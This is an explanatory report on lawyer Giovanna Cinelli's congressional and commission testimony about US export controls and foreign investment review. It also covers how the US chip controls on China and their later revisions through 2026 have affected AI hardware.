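# Giovanna Cinelli on export controls for AI and emerging technology

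## Who is Giovanna Cinelli, and how do US export controls work?

Giovanna M. Cinelli is an American lawyer who specialises in export controls, the government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad and to whom. She spent most of her career advising companies on these rules. Between 2018 and 2024 she also testified three times in Washington on how the United States should keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, especially China. Export controls affect AI largely through hardware, because the most advanced AI models need advanced chips and the US government restricts where those chips may go.

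Cinelli now works for the Department of War, the current name of the Defense Department. Her official biography, the department's Office of General Counsel page *Giovanna M. Cinelli*, gives her post as Deputy General Counsel for a group of weapons programmes that includes submarines, unmanned vehicles and the Golden Dome missile defence project. She left private practice in March 2025 to become Deputy General Counsel at the Department of Homeland Security, where her work included trade and foreign investment. For part of that time she was also acting Judge Advocate General of the Coast Guard, its chief lawyer, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *AY26 Flag Officer and Senior Executive Service Assignments* (2025) lists her in that post. Some online profiles are out of date, including the National Security Institute's *Giovanna M. Cinelli* page, which still lists her as a law firm partner. All three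 testimonies predate her move to government, so they present her views as a private practitioner, not those of the departments she has since joined.

### Her career and her testimony

Cinelli led the international trade and national security practice at the law firm Morgan Lewis & Bockius from its Washington office. Her clients were defence, aerospace, financial, private equity, software and other high-technology companies, according to *Giovanna M. Cinelli*, a 2024 biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Morgan Lewis credits her with dozens of export investigations and six consent agreements, which are negotiated settlements with the State Department over violations. She also appeared as an expert witness in trials and arbitrations. Alongside her legal work, she served as an intelligence officer in the Naval Reserve, specialising in Soviet submarines.

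From 1992 she sat on federal advisory committees, through which people from industry advise the agencies that write the rules. She belonged to the State Department's Defense Trade Advisory Group from 1992 to 2008 and again from 2014. At the Commerce Department she served on the Regulations and Procedures Technical Advisory Committee from 1992 to 2001, the last two years as vice chair, and she joined the department's export council for Virginia and the District of Columbia in 2011. She told the Commission in 2021 that she had taken part in several rounds of export reform through these appointments, and had seen how the Clinton and Obama reforms affected the companies that had to comply. Her testimony reflects that experience throughout, with at least as much concern for whether a compliance department can carry out a rule as for what the rule requires.

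The National Security Institute, a policy centre at George Mason University's law school, made her a visiting fellow in 2019 and later a fellow. She used that title rather than her law firm's for two of her three testimonies.

- On April 12, 2018 she appeared before the House Subcommittee on Monetary Policy and Trade. The subject was a bill to widen the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risk. The bill became the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) later that year. The House Committee on Financial Services' *H.R. 4311, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2017* (2018) names her as one of five witnesses.
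- On September 8, 2021 she appeared before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on U.S.-China Relations in 2021* (2021) places her on a panel about export controls and foreign investment review, with the export control lawyer Kevin Wolf. Cinelli (2021), in *Assessing Export Controls and Foreign Investment Review*, her written statement, dealt with weaknesses in investment review and with the way FIRRMA had tied it to export control lists.
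- On May 23, 2024 she returned to the same Commission for a panel on limiting the flow of key technologies to China. Cinelli (2024), in *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field*, explained how the export rules work and took the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and April 2024 as her case study.

She testified in a personal capacity all three times. Morgan Lewis (2018) said so in its notice of the House hearing, and she told the Commission both times that the views were hers alone. The firm also stated in that notice, and again in Morgan Lewis (2024), that her practice advised defence and technology companies. These companies have to obey the rules she was discussing.

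Her name is also on many shorter pieces, but these are much weaker evidence of what she thinks. The National Security Institute's *Giovanna Cinelli In The News* has 25 entries from November 2019 to July 2024. Twenty-one link to Morgan Lewis or to JD Supra, a site where law firms republish their work. Most are client alerts, usually written with colleagues, under titles such as "OFAC Amends the Syrian Sanction Regulations: What's Next?" These alerts explain what a new rule requires and when it takes effect. They seldom take a position on whether the rule is wise, and when they do, a reader can't tell which co-author held the view. The list is also slightly unreliable, since it credits her with writing a Penn State University announcement about a graduation speaker.

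### From the item to the licence

Cinelli begins her 2024 history of formal US export controls with the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in 1917 (her text gives the wrong year). The most important statute here is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these regulations. They mainly cover dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. Since the Obama-era reforms, they also cover some purely military items, such as Cinelli's example of fasteners for stealth applications.

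US export controls use the terms "item" and "export" broadly. An item can be a product, material, equipment, software or technology, and technology includes know-how. The rules apply when an item leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another, or changes hands inside a foreign country. They also apply when someone releases controlled technology to a foreign person, which can happen by email or in a US laboratory.

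An exporter therefore starts by checking whether the EAR govern the item, because that determines which agency to ask for permission. The EAR cover most items in the United States and most American-origin items abroad, but other agencies control some items. The State Department controls weapons and military equipment through the United States Munitions List, and the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control nuclear items.

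If the EAR apply, the exporter classifies the item by finding its place on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a classification number and describes an item by its technical specifications and performance. It also gives the reasons for control, such as national security, regional stability or nonproliferation, and the resulting licensing policy. Most entries come from agreements with other countries, though the United States can add its own. Companies do most of the classification themselves. They can ask the government for a ruling, but according to Cinelli they complete thousands of classifications that officials may never see. The work requires engineers as well as lawyers, and companies have to repeat it when the product or the list changes.

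Many items subject to the EAR match no entry and fall into a residual class called EAR99. Cinelli's examples include safety pins, a GPS-enabled tactical digital camera and a system for processing climate data. The regulations contain no technical description of EAR99 items and no separate reason for controlling them. Most can be exported without a licence, though even a safety pin may need one if the buyer is under sanctions. Cinelli objects that the class leaves officials unaware of much of what is exported.

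The exporter next looks at the destination, the end user and the end use. For an item on the Commerce Control List, these three factors and the reason for control together determine whether a licence is needed, so the same chip may go to one country without a licence but need one for another.

Exporters check a buyer by screening names against government lists, three of which Cinelli singles out. The Denied Persons List contains people and firms that have lost their export privileges, and the Unverified List contains parties whose bona fides BIS could not confirm. The Entity List, the best known, names foreign parties that may receive some or all items subject to the EAR only under a licence. An entry may cover everything down to EAR99, leave out EAR99 items, or cover only certain products, so an exporter who finds a buyer on the list has to read the entry and its footnotes to learn what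 is restricted. Even if screening finds no match, the exporter must also look into the parties and the activity as far as the risk requires.

The exporter then has three ways to proceed. The transaction may need no licence. It may need one but qualify for a licence exception, a standing authorisation that exporters can use once they have checked for themselves that they meet every condition. Cinelli counted 17 of these exceptions in 2021. No agency confirms the exporter's reading in advance, so the exporter keeps records, and BIS may never learn of the shipment unless it asks. Cinelli criticises this feature. If neither route is available, the exporter applies to BIS for an individual licence and waits for a decision.

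BIS chairs the review of an application, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy give their opinions on it. Cinelli describes two presumptions that may guide the reviewers. Under a presumption of approval they intend to grant the licence unless they find a national security or foreign policy reason against it. A presumption of denial tilts the review the other way, and it tends to apply to countries and parties under sanctions. (The regulations also provide for case-by-case review with no such tilt, which her summary omits.)

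A presumption is only a starting point, however. An application to ship to an ally can fail if something about the deal worries the reviewers, and BIS can approve a sale despite a presumption of denial if it decides that conditions would deal with the risk. It might limit what the buyer may do with the item, shorten the licence period or require regular reports on how the buyer is using it. The rules are designed to allow such approvals, so a company on the Entity List can lawfully receive American goods.

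BIS may grant a licence application, grant it with conditions, deny it, or return it without action. It returns an application when the exporter didn't need a licence, or when BIS has no jurisdiction because the exporter misclassified the item. The applicant is responsible for the accuracy of the whole file, and a false statement or material omission can itself be a violation.

### One chip sale, and one mistake

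Suppose a data-centre operator in Malaysia orders several thousand AI chips from a California company. The chips are commercial products in the United States, so the EAR apply. The company's engineers calculate the chips' processing performance, compare it with the thresholds on the Commerce Control List, and find that the chips fall under the entry for advanced computing chips.

That result determines what the company must find out about its customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the parties meet certain reporting requirements. The rule also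 restricts sales to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power remotely to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The seller therefore has to find out who owns the data centre operator and who rents its machines. If the operator is a Malaysian company with local customers, the seller applies for a licence, which BIS may grant on condition that the operator reports who is using the chips.

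Now suppose the engineers miscalculated the chip's performance, and the company classified it as an ordinary commercial processor. That error makes the company's later decisions wrong, even though each is reasonable given the classification. The company finds no licence requirement for Malaysia, and it has no reason to trace the operator's owners or tenants as closely as it would have to for advanced chips. If the operator is on the Entity List for advanced chips only, the company reads the entry and wrongly concludes that it doesn't apply. The company ships the chips without applying for a licence and files a record with the wrong classification number.

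Cinelli compares this to the "fruit of the poisonous tree", the doctrine under which American courts exclude evidence that police obtained through an illegal search. The comparison fits the way the error spreads, since even a careful check of the buyer can't correct a mistake about the chip. A company can also make the opposite mistake and spend months on a licence application that BIS returns because the item never needed a licence. By her account, the two errors BIS cites most often in its civil enforcement cases are misclassifying an item and failing to notice that a party to the deal is under sanctions.

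The California company in this example sells chips but keeps its designs, its engineers and the choice of its next customer. CFIUS, an interagency committee chaired by the Treasury, deals instead with foreign investors who want to buy the company or a stake in it. Cinelli explained the difference in 2021 in terms of control, saying that the buyer of a product may gain a capability, but the buyer of the producer also gains a say over design, development, supply chain and sales.

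## Why did she think the government was missing transfers of emerging technology?

Cinelli thought officials were missing transfers of emerging technology because the law often didn't require anyone to report them. She made this argument to Congress in April 2018, when she testified in favour of FIRRMA, then a bill. At that time CFIUS could review a foreign investment only if it gave the investor control of an American business, and the parties to a deal could choose whether to notify the committee.

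### The visibility argument in 2018

Her written statement, which the House Committee on Financial Services published with the hearing record, describes the deals that CFIUS could not reach. These included minority stakes that fell short of control and businesses that a foreign investor built from scratch. CFIUS also could not reach joint ventures or sales of a bankrupt firm's assets unless it could find that a "US business" was involved. Buyers and sellers sometimes adjusted ownership shares, board seats or access to assets to reduce the likely concerns, then decided not to file. She wrote that some foreign parties tried and failed to get a technology through an export licence, then set out to buy the company that owned it.

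Even when CFIUS reviewed a deal, it saw what she called a "slice in time". It asked on its forms about the buyer's earlier filings, but not about purchases in the same industry that the buyer had never reported to the committee. CFIUS could therefore clear a purchase without realising that it gave one foreign company control over the supply of a component.

Export controls apply to technology however it changes hands, but Cinelli said that putting a technology on a control list doesn't mean officials will see where it goes. She was answering Representative Denny Heck, a co-sponsor of the bill, who had asked what she meant by a loss of visibility. Officials learn of a transfer when an exporter applies for a licence, and a licence exception removes the need to apply. She counted at least 18 of these self-executing authorisations in the Commerce Department's rules. She said a company using one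 to transfer technology files nothing with customs, the Census Bureau or anyone else.

That was too sweeping, because a few exceptions do require reports. The exception for encryption products, for example, requires some exporters to report their sales twice a year. But her description fits most transfers of know-how, which can be emailed and never pass through a port.

She was more concerned about what officials do with incomplete information than about any single transfer. They judge which technologies are critical, and what the next generation will look like, partly from the applications and notices companies send them. If most transfers produce no paperwork, officials are drawing up control lists from an unrepresentative sample. She also told the subcommittee that adding a technology to the lists took six months, and that by then the listing was out of date.

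Cinelli said that "by some calculations" 20,000 to 40,000 cross-border activities a year resulted in some transfer of technology. Another witness, David Marchick of the investment firm Carlyle, said CFIUS had reviewed 240 deals the year before, which is about 1% of that number. This suggests that many transfers went unreviewed, but she didn't say who had made the calculations or how many of the transfers were sensitive.

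Michael Brown, a former chief executive of the software company Symantec, had better evidence of a specific gap. He had studied Chinese technology investment for the Defense Department and told the subcommittee that Chinese investors took part in 16% of American venture capital deals in 2015. Because investors look at many more companies than they fund, he estimated that Chinese investors together had seen about half of recent deals. He knew of no critical emerging technology, such as AI or quantum computing, on the export control list. He also doubted that young companies knew the export rules well enough to follow them.

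### The replies at the hearing

Clay Lowery, who had chaired CFIUS at the Treasury, responded to Cinelli's figure by asking how many of those 20,000 to 40,000 transactions the bill would capture, and how many only because of their corporate structure. He said an American company would need a review to transfer a technology abroad through a joint venture, but not to transfer the same technology under an ordinary contract. He expected the caseload to rise from about 200 a year to several thousand and overwhelm the system. By his estimate, CFIUS had about 100 people, who were not experts in the technologies, while Defense, Commerce and State had about 500 already working on export controls.

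Jonathan Kallmer spoke for the Information Technology Industry Council, whose 63 member companies would have faced many of the new filings. He argued that export controls were the right tool because the danger came from the technology, not the type of deal. The controls could already cover know-how, particular users and particular uses, and the government could quickly impose one on its own if it saw that a dangerous technology was about to leave. Kallmer conceded that the system wasn't working as it should. But he made this case before Cinelli had explained the licence exceptions, so he never addressed her point that a company can lawfully export a controlled item without the government knowing.

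Representative Trey Hollingsworth answered that point. He wanted the rules to catch every transaction that could be a problem and no others. He said the goal was not to have everyone write to the government whenever a transaction crossed a border, and that the exemptions were "in place for good reason". This is their main disagreement. Hollingsworth's approach works if officials already know which technologies and buyers are dangerous, but Cinelli thought they couldn't know this without seeing more of the ordinary transactions.

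Representative Robert Pittenger, the bill's author, said that CFIUS filing was voluntary, so nobody should expect 20,000 applications, and that the Treasury expected nowhere near that many. This was a fair reply to Lowery's worry about the number of filings, but it weakened Cinelli's case for the bill. If companies could still choose not to file, CFIUS still wouldn't know about the deals they didn't report, which was the problem she had just complained about.

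Cinelli's answer to the flood was a clause in the bill that let CFIUS exempt certain transactions if other laws dealt adequately with the risk. Export control law was the obvious candidate, but she had said it left officials unaware of many transfers. Her answer would work only if CFIUS refused to treat a self-executing exception as adequate protection.

A simpler remedy would have been to make exporters report what they send under an exception, without making them wait for permission. Officials would have gotten the information, and CFIUS would not have had to review thousands of harmless deals. Cinelli came close to proposing this when she urged Congress to examine how the exceptions were working while it considered a separate export control bill. Her strongest evidence was about the export rules, and it supported changing them at least as well as it supported widening investment review.

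### Three tests, and the EAR99 figures

FIRRMA, which became law in August 2018, gave CFIUS power over some minority investments and made some filings mandatory for the first time. Three years later, Cinelli still thought the government was missing transfers of emerging technology, and she explained why at greater length to the U.S.-China commission.

She traced the problem to the 1990s, when Washington moved from trying to deny or delay foreign access to American technology to what she called a "run faster" approach. Officials assumed that American industry would stay several generations ahead and could safely sell older technology. The Commerce Department replaced licence requirements with exceptions and changed the technical thresholds on its list, which moved more products into EAR99. Over the same period, government research budgets fell and private companies took over more of the research.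 Officials therefore had less direct knowledge of new technology just as they were asking for fewer licence applications.

She proposed that successful control regimes depend on visibility, accountability and oversight. Visibility means that officials know what research is under way, who is doing it and what it is for. Without it, they write rules that are too broad or too narrow. Accountability means that a company can find out who made a decision, by what standard, and how to challenge it. She cited a 2009 criminal case in which Judge Frank Easterbrook condemned a secret export designation that officials kept "in a desk drawer" until the trial. Oversight means that Congress checks how the agencies use their powers, and that the agencies tell Congress enough for it to do so. Her tests would require exporters to report more and officials to explain more.

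To show that the government had poor visibility into transfers, Cinelli counted the classification rulings that the State Department published between 2010 and 2020. Companies ask for these rulings when they aren't sure whether an item falls under State's rules for weapons or Commerce's rules for other goods. About 84% of the items fell under Commerce's rules, and about 26% of those were EAR99, the class with the fewest restrictions. That is roughly 22% of all the items.

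The EAR99 items included a tablet computer for a portable system that neutralises chemical agents, and software that tracks aircraft, drones, birds and cars. The label alone doesn't show whether such an item has a military use or whether someone could modify it. An official who wanted to know where the tracking software had gone would have to ask the company for its records.

These percentages describe items that companies submitted for a ruling, not a sample of American exports. Cinelli acknowledged this and thought the true share of EAR99 items was probably higher, because companies classify thousands of products themselves. That is plausible, since few people ask the State Department about an ordinary product. But the figures don't establish her claim that the drift towards EAR99 was continuing, because she added up 11 years of rulings without comparing the early years with the later ones.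 The rulings are also an odd example of missing information, because officials had examined every item, although they couldn't see the shipments that followed.

Her most detailed example was a plate of 99.95% pure tantalum, a metal on the government's list of critical minerals. The export agencies, with advice from the Defense Department, classified the plate as EAR99, even though the Interior and Defense Departments regarded the supply of tantalum as a national security concern. Cinelli took this as a sign that agencies can reach conflicting decisions about the same material. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the minerals list is mainly about whether the United States can get enough of a material, while export controls are mainly about what a foreign buyer could do with it.

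### How CFIUS came to depend on the export lists

Cinelli also thought FIRRMA had created a new problem by making part of CFIUS's power depend on decisions at the Commerce Department. David Hanke, who helped draft the bill as an aide to Senator John Cornyn, explained how this happened when he testified alongside her before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2021. The original bill would have let CFIUS review certain technology joint ventures overseas, but industry strongly opposed this and Congress dropped it. As a compromise, section 1758 of ECRA required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" and control their export.

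Hanke described emerging technologies as the cutting-edge work of start-ups and other small companies. Foundational technologies are mature ones, such as older generations of semiconductors, that Commerce had stopped controlling even though American companies still held valuable know-how. Section 1758 covers only technologies essential to national security. It also requires officials to consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, whether controls would hold back American development, and whether they would stop the technology from spreading.

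The Senate's version of FIRRMA would have let CFIUS decide for itself which technologies mattered enough to review. House negotiators gave that decision to Commerce. The effect is easiest to see in a small investment. Say a Chinese-backed fund buys 10% of an American start-up that is developing a new quantum sensor, and the deal gives the fund an observer's seat on the board. If BIS has put the technology on the Commerce Control List, it counts as a critical technology and CFIUS can review the investment. If BIS hasn't, CFIUS generally has no power over the deal, however worried its members are. (It could still act if the fund gained control, or if the start-up held sensitive personal data or ran critical infrastructure.)

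Cinelli had four objections to this arrangement. One was that it put emerging technologies under the EAR by default and set no timetable, even for urgent cases. Some of these technologies might fit better under the rules of the State Department, the Energy Department or the drug regulators.

She also objected to waiting for other countries. Most entries on the American control list come from international agreements, which can take many months to reach it. Until then, a technology can leave the country freely, and CFIUS may be unable to review a small investment in the company that makes it. In 2012, BIS created a temporary classification for items awaiting a permanent decision, but Cinelli noted that there was little public information on how often BIS had used it.

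Her third objection was that buying a product is different from buying its producer, so an export list is a poor guide to which investments are dangerous. Her fourth was that Congress had already given other agencies relevant powers. A 2018 defence law, for example, authorised the Secretary of Defense to keep a list of critical technologies and use it in decisions on export licensing and foreign investment. The tie to ECRA might prevent Defense from using that knowledge in CFIUS.

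### Was BIS too slow?

Jeremy Pelter, the acting head of BIS, defended the agency's record earlier the same day. BIS had added 37 emerging technologies to the Commerce Control List through four rules in 2019 and 2020, and partner countries had agreed to control 36 of them. Pelter said new technologies are hard to define while researchers are still working out what is possible. He argued that if other countries already sell a technology, an American control hurts American companies and China buys the technology elsewhere.

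BIS had made much less progress on foundational technologies and had identified none by the hearing. It asked for public comments in August 2020, two years after the law passed, and received about 80. Commissioner Derek Scissors pressed for a date, but Pelter refused to give one. Scissors also asked how Congress should judge the agency's progress on emerging technologies, and Pelter said there was no specific number to aim for. The figure of 37 is hard to interpret because nobody had said how many technologies should be on the list.

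Hanke largely agreed with Cinelli. He said that neither of the gaps Congress had identified, overseas joint ventures and small investments in start-ups, had closed, and that CFIUS could not do its job if it had to wait years for power over deals in the most important technologies. His agreement gives her view some support because he knew what the bill's sponsors had intended, although he was also defending a law he had helped to write.

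### What she wanted Congress to change

Cinelli recommended that Congress untie the two laws, which she called "disentangling not decoupling". Commerce would keep its power to identify emerging and foundational technologies, but other members of CFIUS could also name technologies that would bring a deal under the committee's jurisdiction. If Congress preferred to keep the laws tied, it could at least let other CFIUS agencies, such as Defense and Energy, designate technologies themselves.

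She also asked Congress to consider Senator Tom Cotton's proposal to make the Defense Department the permanent deputy chair of CFIUS. The Treasury, as chair, decides which agencies may lead a review alongside it, and Cinelli thought this gave security agencies too little influence. She wanted agencies to be able to choose that role for themselves. Pelter told the Commission that he knew of no agency that had asked to join a CFIUS review and been turned away. That suggests agencies could take part in reviews, but it doesn't show whether they had enough influence over them.

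Bankruptcy sales were another gap. A court selling a failed company's assets may treat its technology like any other property, and bankruptcy judges had no formal way to consult CFIUS. Cinelli proposed that Congress let the courts consider national security in these sales and speak directly to the Defense Department, with an ombudsman to identify the cases that needed attention.

Kevin Wolf, the third witness on the panel, had run export control policy at Commerce from 2010 to 2017, and he saw the problem differently. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wolf (2021) argued that ECRA already gave the government the legal powers it needed, but that the government lacked a clear definition of "national security" for controls on China that go beyond weapons and other military uses. Officials who want to stop a missile programme can work out which parts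 and software a missile needs, but if the goal is to stay ahead of China in a commercial technology, they can't decide what to control until someone has said exactly what the controls are meant to achieve. Wolf also asked Congress to fund the section 1758 process properly and be patient with it.

Cinelli agreed at the hearing that definitions were sometimes inadequate. But in her written testimony, she said that the open-ended meaning of national security was essential because it let the government adapt as circumstances changed. She accepted that agencies applying different laws would sometimes reach inconsistent results. If her proposal let several agencies designate technologies without a shared definition, CFIUS would gain power sooner, but investors could face several lists drawn up for different reasons. She also told the hearing that companies need to know what they must comply with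 and when. Her plan would need some common standard to give them that clarity, and she didn't propose one.

Her most far-reaching idea came from nuclear law. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain nuclear information is "born restricted", meaning restrictions apply from the moment someone creates it until the government lifts them. In an attachment to her testimony, she asked only whether emerging technology might benefit from similar treatment. She was less tentative when she spoke, telling the commissioners she thought the same approach "can apply" to both export controls and FIRRMA.

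This would end the problem of technology leaving while officials decide whether to list it. But emerging technology is harder to recognise as a category than nuclear information. A start-up would have to know that its work was restricted before any official had described it, and Brown had already doubted that start-ups understood the existing rules. Cinelli didn't say how the law would define the category or how quickly officials would have to release harmless work from it.

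In 2022 BIS made section 1758 easier to use by no longer classifying technologies as either emerging or foundational. That August it listed four "section 1758 technologies", including software for designing a new type of transistor used in advanced chips. BIS listed them only after partner countries had agreed to control them. FIRRMA still relied on such listings to define part of CFIUS's reach, an arrangement Cinelli had asked Congress to undo a year earlier.

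## Did the chip controls on China work in her view, and should Washington have waited for its allies?

In her 2024 testimony, Cinelli did not say whether the chip controls had slowed China or argue that the United States should have waited for its allies before imposing them. She objected to the way the government made the rules. Her written statement includes a case study of a rule that BIS issued quickly in October 2022, revised a year later and corrected in April 2024. She thought these changes burdened companies, universities and suppliers, and that even the government found it hard to keep up with them.

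### Three rules in 18 months

The October 2022 rule came two months after BIS listed its first "section 1758 technologies", but BIS did not use section 1758 for it, which requires a public comment period before a control takes effect. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024), Kevin Wolf, again on the panel with Cinelli, pointed out that BIS had skipped this step because of what it called an "urgent need" to counter China. BIS asked for comments after publication instead.

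The rule required a licence to send advanced computing chips to China, and it defined them by two measurements. The first was processing performance, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold was 4,800. The second was the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. That threshold was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, then a standard AI chip, needed a licence because it scores 4,992 (312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers) and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second.

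BIS also restricted what could go into Chinese supercomputers and chip factories. Exporters needed a licence for any item, even an EAR99 one, that they knew would help a Chinese factory make advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant roughly the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer. Americans needed a licence to help such a factory even if they supplied no American items. Cinelli noted that exporters now had to find out what was happening inside Chinese plants, some of which made both advanced and older chips.

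Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and later the H800 for the Chinese market. These chips kept the processing performance that mattered for AI but exchanged data more slowly. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could sell these two to China without one.

In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by dropping the data-exchange test and adding a test of performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area. A chip now needed a licence if its processing performance reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 and the chip was dense enough. The density test stops a seller from avoiding the limit by replacing one large chip with several small ones. The A800 and H800 both needed licences under the new rule.

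At the same time, BIS began requiring exporters to notify it before shipping certain chips just below the threshold, and it exempted some chips for consumer products, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, an alert from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies headquartered in China could no longer avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery in another country, because it now applied to them worldwide.

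In her account of the 2023 rule, Cinelli puts more weight on companies' complaints to BIS that the first rule was vague, hard to apply and in places ineffective. BIS answered some of their questions about what help Americans could give. It also abolished some of the classifications it had created a year earlier and moved their contents into older entries, so companies that had just reclassified their products had to reclassify them again.

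The third rule, of April 4, 2024, was officially a set of corrections and clarifications. By Cinelli's account, it restored restrictions on items that the earlier rules had excluded or left out. It also changed the performance figures in several semiconductor entries, required exporters to check more about their customers, and revised the licensing policy for some destinations, including Macau.

She thought the restored restrictions were the worst part. A company that learns an item is no longer controlled may sign contracts, share designs with foreign staff and stop applying for licences. If BIS then controls the item again, the company has to undo all of that. The argument is convincing, but she didn't name an item this had happened to or estimate what the changes cost.

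Cinelli reported that Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, had said in a speech that the government believed the threat required swift, unilateral action. She called this understandable but said it placed a heavy burden on the people who had to comply.

Another witness, former White House official Peter Harrell, saw the revisions as a strength in *Testimony of Peter E. Harrell* (2024). He argued that a government should start with fairly narrow controls, watch how companies get around them, and widen them as it learns. This approach also reduces the risk of unintended damage, which could be large in an economy the size of China's.

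Harrell's argument works well for the change to the chip thresholds in October 2023, when BIS was reacting to chips that did not exist when it wrote the first rule. It is less convincing for April 2024, when BIS was correcting its own mistakes by putting back items that an earlier rule had omitted. A comment period before the first rule might have caught some of the errors.

### Evidence that the controls slowed China

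Commissioner Kimberly Glas asked the witnesses for a letter grade on the effectiveness and enforcement of US export controls. Cinelli declined, joking that her Catholic school had used numbers. She talked instead about which violations BIS chose to punish and what companies learned from those cases.

She came closest to a verdict on the chip controls elsewhere in the hearing. In her opening remarks she said that any system that only reacts to events "is destined to be behind". Later, when discussing limits on American investment in Chinese AI and quantum companies, she said that unless the government defined these technologies properly, it would keep reacting to events and its efforts would be ineffective. But that prediction was about vague rules, and she thought semiconductors were the one field mature enough for clear definitions, so we can infer little from it about what she thought the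 chip controls had achieved.

Wolf did judge the controls, although he said he was relying on anecdotes and impressions. He told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that controls shared with allies on specific chipmaking equipment would be "quite effective" at delaying China's production of advanced chips. He also thought the United States had used its foreign direct product rules effectively. These rules extend US controls to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. But no other country had copied the US limits on helping Chinese chip factories or on supplying companies on the Entity List, and he said these controls were quickly losing their effect. If an American engineer stops servicing a machine in a Chinese factory, a foreign competitor can take over the work.

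Harrell expected the controls to slow China's progress in chips and AI if the government enforced them well. Neither he nor Wolf measured their effect. Wolf told the commissioners that BIS didn't have the resources to evaluate most of its own controls properly, and he wanted Congress to fund an office to do it. Cinelli didn't say whether the controls had worked, which is easier to excuse because the agency in charge couldn't say either.

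The evidence since then is mixed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, so the first version of the rule did not stop it from building a strong model. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. This suggests that the controls held it back, though he didn't say by how much.

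Introl, a data-centre services company, says in a 2026 blog post, *BIS Export Policy Shift*, that the controls have widened the American lead in computing power. This is weak evidence, because American companies have spent heavily on data centres since 2022 and the gap could have grown without any controls. Measuring the effect of the controls would require an estimate of how much computing power China would have had without them.

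### Later changes to the chip rules

BIS has changed course several times since the hearing. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Most of the requirements were due to begin on May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On May 13, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

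But BIS left the rule in its regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) says it was unclear during that time which parts still applied. For example, it was unclear whether exporters still needed a licence to sell chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China, as BIS had required since 2023. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the May 2025 announcement had created an opening for these sales, and that it is unclear how many chips were exported as a result.

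On Sunday, May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that the licence requirement still applied. The requirement had never lapsed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. This illustrates Cinelli's complaint better than anything in her case study, because for a year companies could not be sure whether a major restriction was in force. More careful drafting might have prevented the confusion over the 2023 requirement, but it would not have saved the AI Diffusion Rule, because a new administration disagreed with the rule.

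BIS also loosened one of the main restrictions. Since January 15, 2026, it has reviewed applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming denial. The H200 has more than three times the processing performance that triggered the 2022 rule. Exporters must show that there are enough chips for American customers and have the chips tested by an independent party in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The total processing performance of the exported chips also may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

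The remote-access rule of November 2026 tightened the controls again. A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent time on one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop this. The restriction applies if the exporter knows that a data centre will supply such customers with more than 12 million units of processing performance. An H200 chip scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them.

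Operators can't stay under the limit by spreading Chinese customers across several sites, because BIS counts linked data centres as one. Operators already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. BIS also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The agency released this rule on November 15 and put it into effect four days later. It is taking comments until January 19, 2027. As in October 2022, companies had to start complying before they could comment. Morrison Foerster found that some of the changes had come as a surprise, and said BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals could be contested.

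### Acting alone or waiting for allies

Cinelli objected in 2021 to waiting for other countries, citing the example of six emerging technologies. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods, agreed to control them in December 2019, but BIS did not add them to the Commerce Control List until October 2020. In those ten months, Cinelli wrote, such technologies were open to "practically unlimited transfers".

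That was a slight exaggeration, since exporters still needed licences for embargoed countries and many sanctioned buyers. The example also doesn't quite support her point about allies, because the other countries had already agreed by December 2019. The ten months she counted were the time Washington then took to put the agreement into its own rules.

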